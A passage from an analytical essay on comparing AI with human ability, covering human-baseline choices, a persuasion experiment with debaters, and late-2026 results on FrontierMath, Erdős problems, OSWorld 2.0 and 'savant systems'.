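The champion beats X in five of the nine possible pairings, X beats Y in five of nine, and Y beats the champion in five of nine. Someone who saw only Y play the champion would say that machines had overtaken people, while someone who saw only X play the champion would say that they had not. We can detect such a circular pattern only if every player plays every other.

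Success can also depend on who else is playing. Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, simulated a game in which 251 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and each agent on the smaller side wins a point. Each agent is a small neural network that remembers which side won in the last few rounds and weakens the connections that produced any losing choice.

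When Wakeling and Bak gave 250 agents a memory of two rounds and one agent a memory of three, the one with the longer memory chose correctly about 99.8% of the time. When they instead spread memories evenly from one to eight rounds, every agent chose correctly less than half the time and would have done better by tossing a coin.

Agents with the same memory tend to move together. When a situation recurs, the agents that won last time repeat their choice, while those that lost choose again at random. About half of the losers therefore make the same choice as before and become the new minority. If a share *x* won last time, the share that wins this time is about (1 − *x*)/2, which settles at one third. An agent that can predict the crowd's choice can exploit it, but only while few others can do the same.

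In this game one agent's win is another's loss, so it models share trading better than theorem proving. A trading program that has far outperformed human traders may lose its advantage once every bank has bought a copy.

Replacing a human worker is different from outperforming one. Bostrom writes of machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". The natural evidence for such substitution is a trial in which a machine does the job for some months and someone measures the results. But a company may replace a person with something worse and cheaper. A shop that swaps its cashiers for self-service tills has not shown that the tills serve customers better. Replacement is therefore evidence of quality only if someone measures the quality of the work after any errors have had time to appear.

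### Which people, and under what conditions

On any of these readings, the result depends on the people chosen. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and each of ten people can answer a random 40. If they work together, and everyone recognises a right answer on seeing it, the group will answer about 99. A machine that scores 80 does twice as well as any of the ten but worse than the group. A real group would gain less from working together, because people tend to know the same things and don't always recognise a right answer.

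Machines benefit from extra attempts in much the same way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a test of reverse-engineering software in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It would be unfair to compare the second figure with the score of a person who had only one attempt.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, recommends that developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. Those without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring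 2025 against this standard. Many of the details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the three.

Small choices in setting a human baseline can matter a good deal. ARC Prize, for example, took its baseline from people who completed each level of its games, which left out everyone who gave up.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to give human persuaders a fair chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table shows the shifts in rating relative to those after a chat about something unrelated.

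| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Had the topics a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

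The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. All participants except the random lay people competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still lost to it by 4.1 points, and their improvement on their earlier results was small enough to be due to chance. If Hackenburg and colleagues had tested only random lay people, the AI's lead would have looked about twice as large.

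The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Whether it is fair to slow the AI down depends on what someone wants to know. A campaign deciding whether to use AI for its text messages would use it at full speed, so the full lead is the relevant result. The tie at the slower speed matters more to someone who wonders whether the AI argues better, word for word. It probably doesn't, since its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit in, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

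Some of the speed gap also came from the rules. Hackenburg and colleagues blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. The canvassers may have been at a further disadvantage because much of their experience presumably comes from speaking to people.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. If the criterion is lasting persuasion, the AI still leads, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.6.

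These experiments also measured success one conversation at a time. No participant heard from an AI and a rival human persuader at once, the way voters hear from rival campaigns in an election. The AI might do even better in such a contest, or the human might win by warning people that much of what the AI tells them is false.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The table applies these distinctions to several current claims. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and the Erdős problems are open questions connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. OSWorld 2.0 is a test of office and professional work on a computer.

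| System | Task | Human baseline | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chess programs | Chess | The best individual players | Direct play | Exceed every person |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4 | A design aim, not a measured score | 97.6% solved | Probably exceeds any one mathematician on this set |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 open Erdős problems | Everyone who had tried by August 2026 | One attempt each, with $300 and 72 hours | Solved two that nobody had solved; no overall ranking |
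| Several leading models | Persuading strangers by text | Lay people, canvassers and champion debaters | Conversations of about 14 minutes | Exceed every group tested; tie with the best at human speed and length |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0 | Working time, not a success rate | 32.0% completed in full | Not shown to exceed skilled people |
| Current AI systems in general | Manual dexterity | Ordinary people | No common test | Apparently well below people |

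Chess is the clearest case of a system exceeding human capability, because the system plays against the best human and the rules of the game determine who wins, but it is also the narrowest case.

The two mathematics results have opposite human baselines. Every Tier 4 problem came with a solution, so humanity as a whole would score 100% on Tier 4, though any single mathematician would probably score far less. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a page about a related set of open problems, reports that by late 2025 AI could solve some problems that their designers had meant to be within reach of only leading experts. A measured score for a few such experts, each given a week and a library, would be much better evidence than the designers' intention.

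OpenAI's interest in the result is another reason to treat it with care. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier report on the test, disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Astra took a later version of the test. If that version kept the problems OpenAI had not seen, Astra must have solved nearly all of those too, because a score of 97.6% allows only about one failure.

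Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked because they were important, difficult and still unsolved in August 2026. Humanity therefore scored 0% by design. Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems at the time, of which 652 were open. Mathematicians, with some recent help from machines, had solved the other 565, so humanity would have scored 100% on a test made up of those.

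Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five in total, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. The test is also stricter than the standard mathematicians usually apply to each other's work, since it accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

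Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and doesn't change Astra's official score. A fair comparison would cover what mathematicians without AI and machines each solved after August, and what each spent. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results.

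If the proof in any of these solutions is correct, the machine solved a problem that nobody had solved before, whichever people we compare it with. This does not show that the machine is a better mathematician than the people who had tried the problem, because they may have solved others that it cannot.

Systems look much less capable at office work. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by collecting receipts from an email account and a bank, following a written guide, and responding to a message that changes the claim halfway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score counts how many the agent passes, while full completion requires all of them.

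Full completion and partial scores can give very different impressions. An agent that independently passed each of a task's 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would have a partial score of 95% but complete only 25% of such tasks. The choice between them can also reverse a ranking. When both models could take several actions at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the slightly higher partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%. Someone who has to submit the expense claim will care about full completion, because a claim with the wrong amount is useless even if the rest is correct.

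The best model in XLANG Lab's original tests completed 20.6% of the tasks. Steel.dev's leaderboard has since listed 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, although the leaderboard combines results from different sources and test versions. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

Astra's forty minutes is less than half the human median, but this doesn't show that Astra exceeds people, because the human time is for doing the whole task and Astra's is for an attempt that often leaves something undone. Two people completed each task while XLANG Lab was checking it, which shows that the tasks are possible. They were also helping to correct the test, so their success doesn't show how often other skilled people would succeed.

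There is even less evidence for physical tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that AI systems struggle with manual dexterity, but this is a general observation rather than a measured comparison. They also argue that grasping with five fingers takes intelligence. If so, a definition that covers only "cognitive" performance cannot simply exclude manual tasks.

### Savant systems

Most of these systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls them "savant systems", after savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has one extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept of savant syndrome deeply problematic. Schneider includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, and says they would have to become worse at some things as well as better at others to behave like a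 normal human.

She concludes that a machine need not pass through a humanlike stage on its way to superintelligence, so people who wait for one as a warning may be caught off guard. This seems right, because a machine can improve at its weakest tasks while keeping its superhuman strengths, and its profile of abilities would then never look like a person's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, because as long as machines are built differently from us, we will probably stay better at some things. The difference in design is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay ahead at anything in particular, since a system could be built differently from us and still surpass us at everything.

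A savant system could matter a great deal without exceeding people overall. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". To start this process, the first machine only needs to surpass people at designing machines and whatever skills that requires, not at writing novels or telling jokes.

Such a system would score only slightly higher on a weighted total. On a list of 100 equally weighted abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, a rise from 50 to 100 in one of them adds half a point to the average. If the ability is breaking into computers, that half point may matter to every bank and hospital with a network. OpenAI says Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its own framework for dangerous capabilities. In expert-led tests without its usual safeguards, Astra used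 previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-protected browsers. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

Gaps in ability can also hold a savant system back. Kelly argues that nobody could cure cancer or explain ageing by thought alone, because this takes experiments, and cells and patients take time to respond. A machine brilliant at forming hypotheses would still have to wait for experimental results. The delay limits how fast the machine could make a difference more than whether it could, since a five-year experiment is worth more if it tests a good hypothesis.

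Missing abilities matter less when people can supply them. A program that reads scans better than any doctor but cannot calm a frightened patient will still be useful in a hospital with nurses. Similarly, an unusually persuasive chatbot that cannot open a bank account can still help a fraudster, who can open the account himself.
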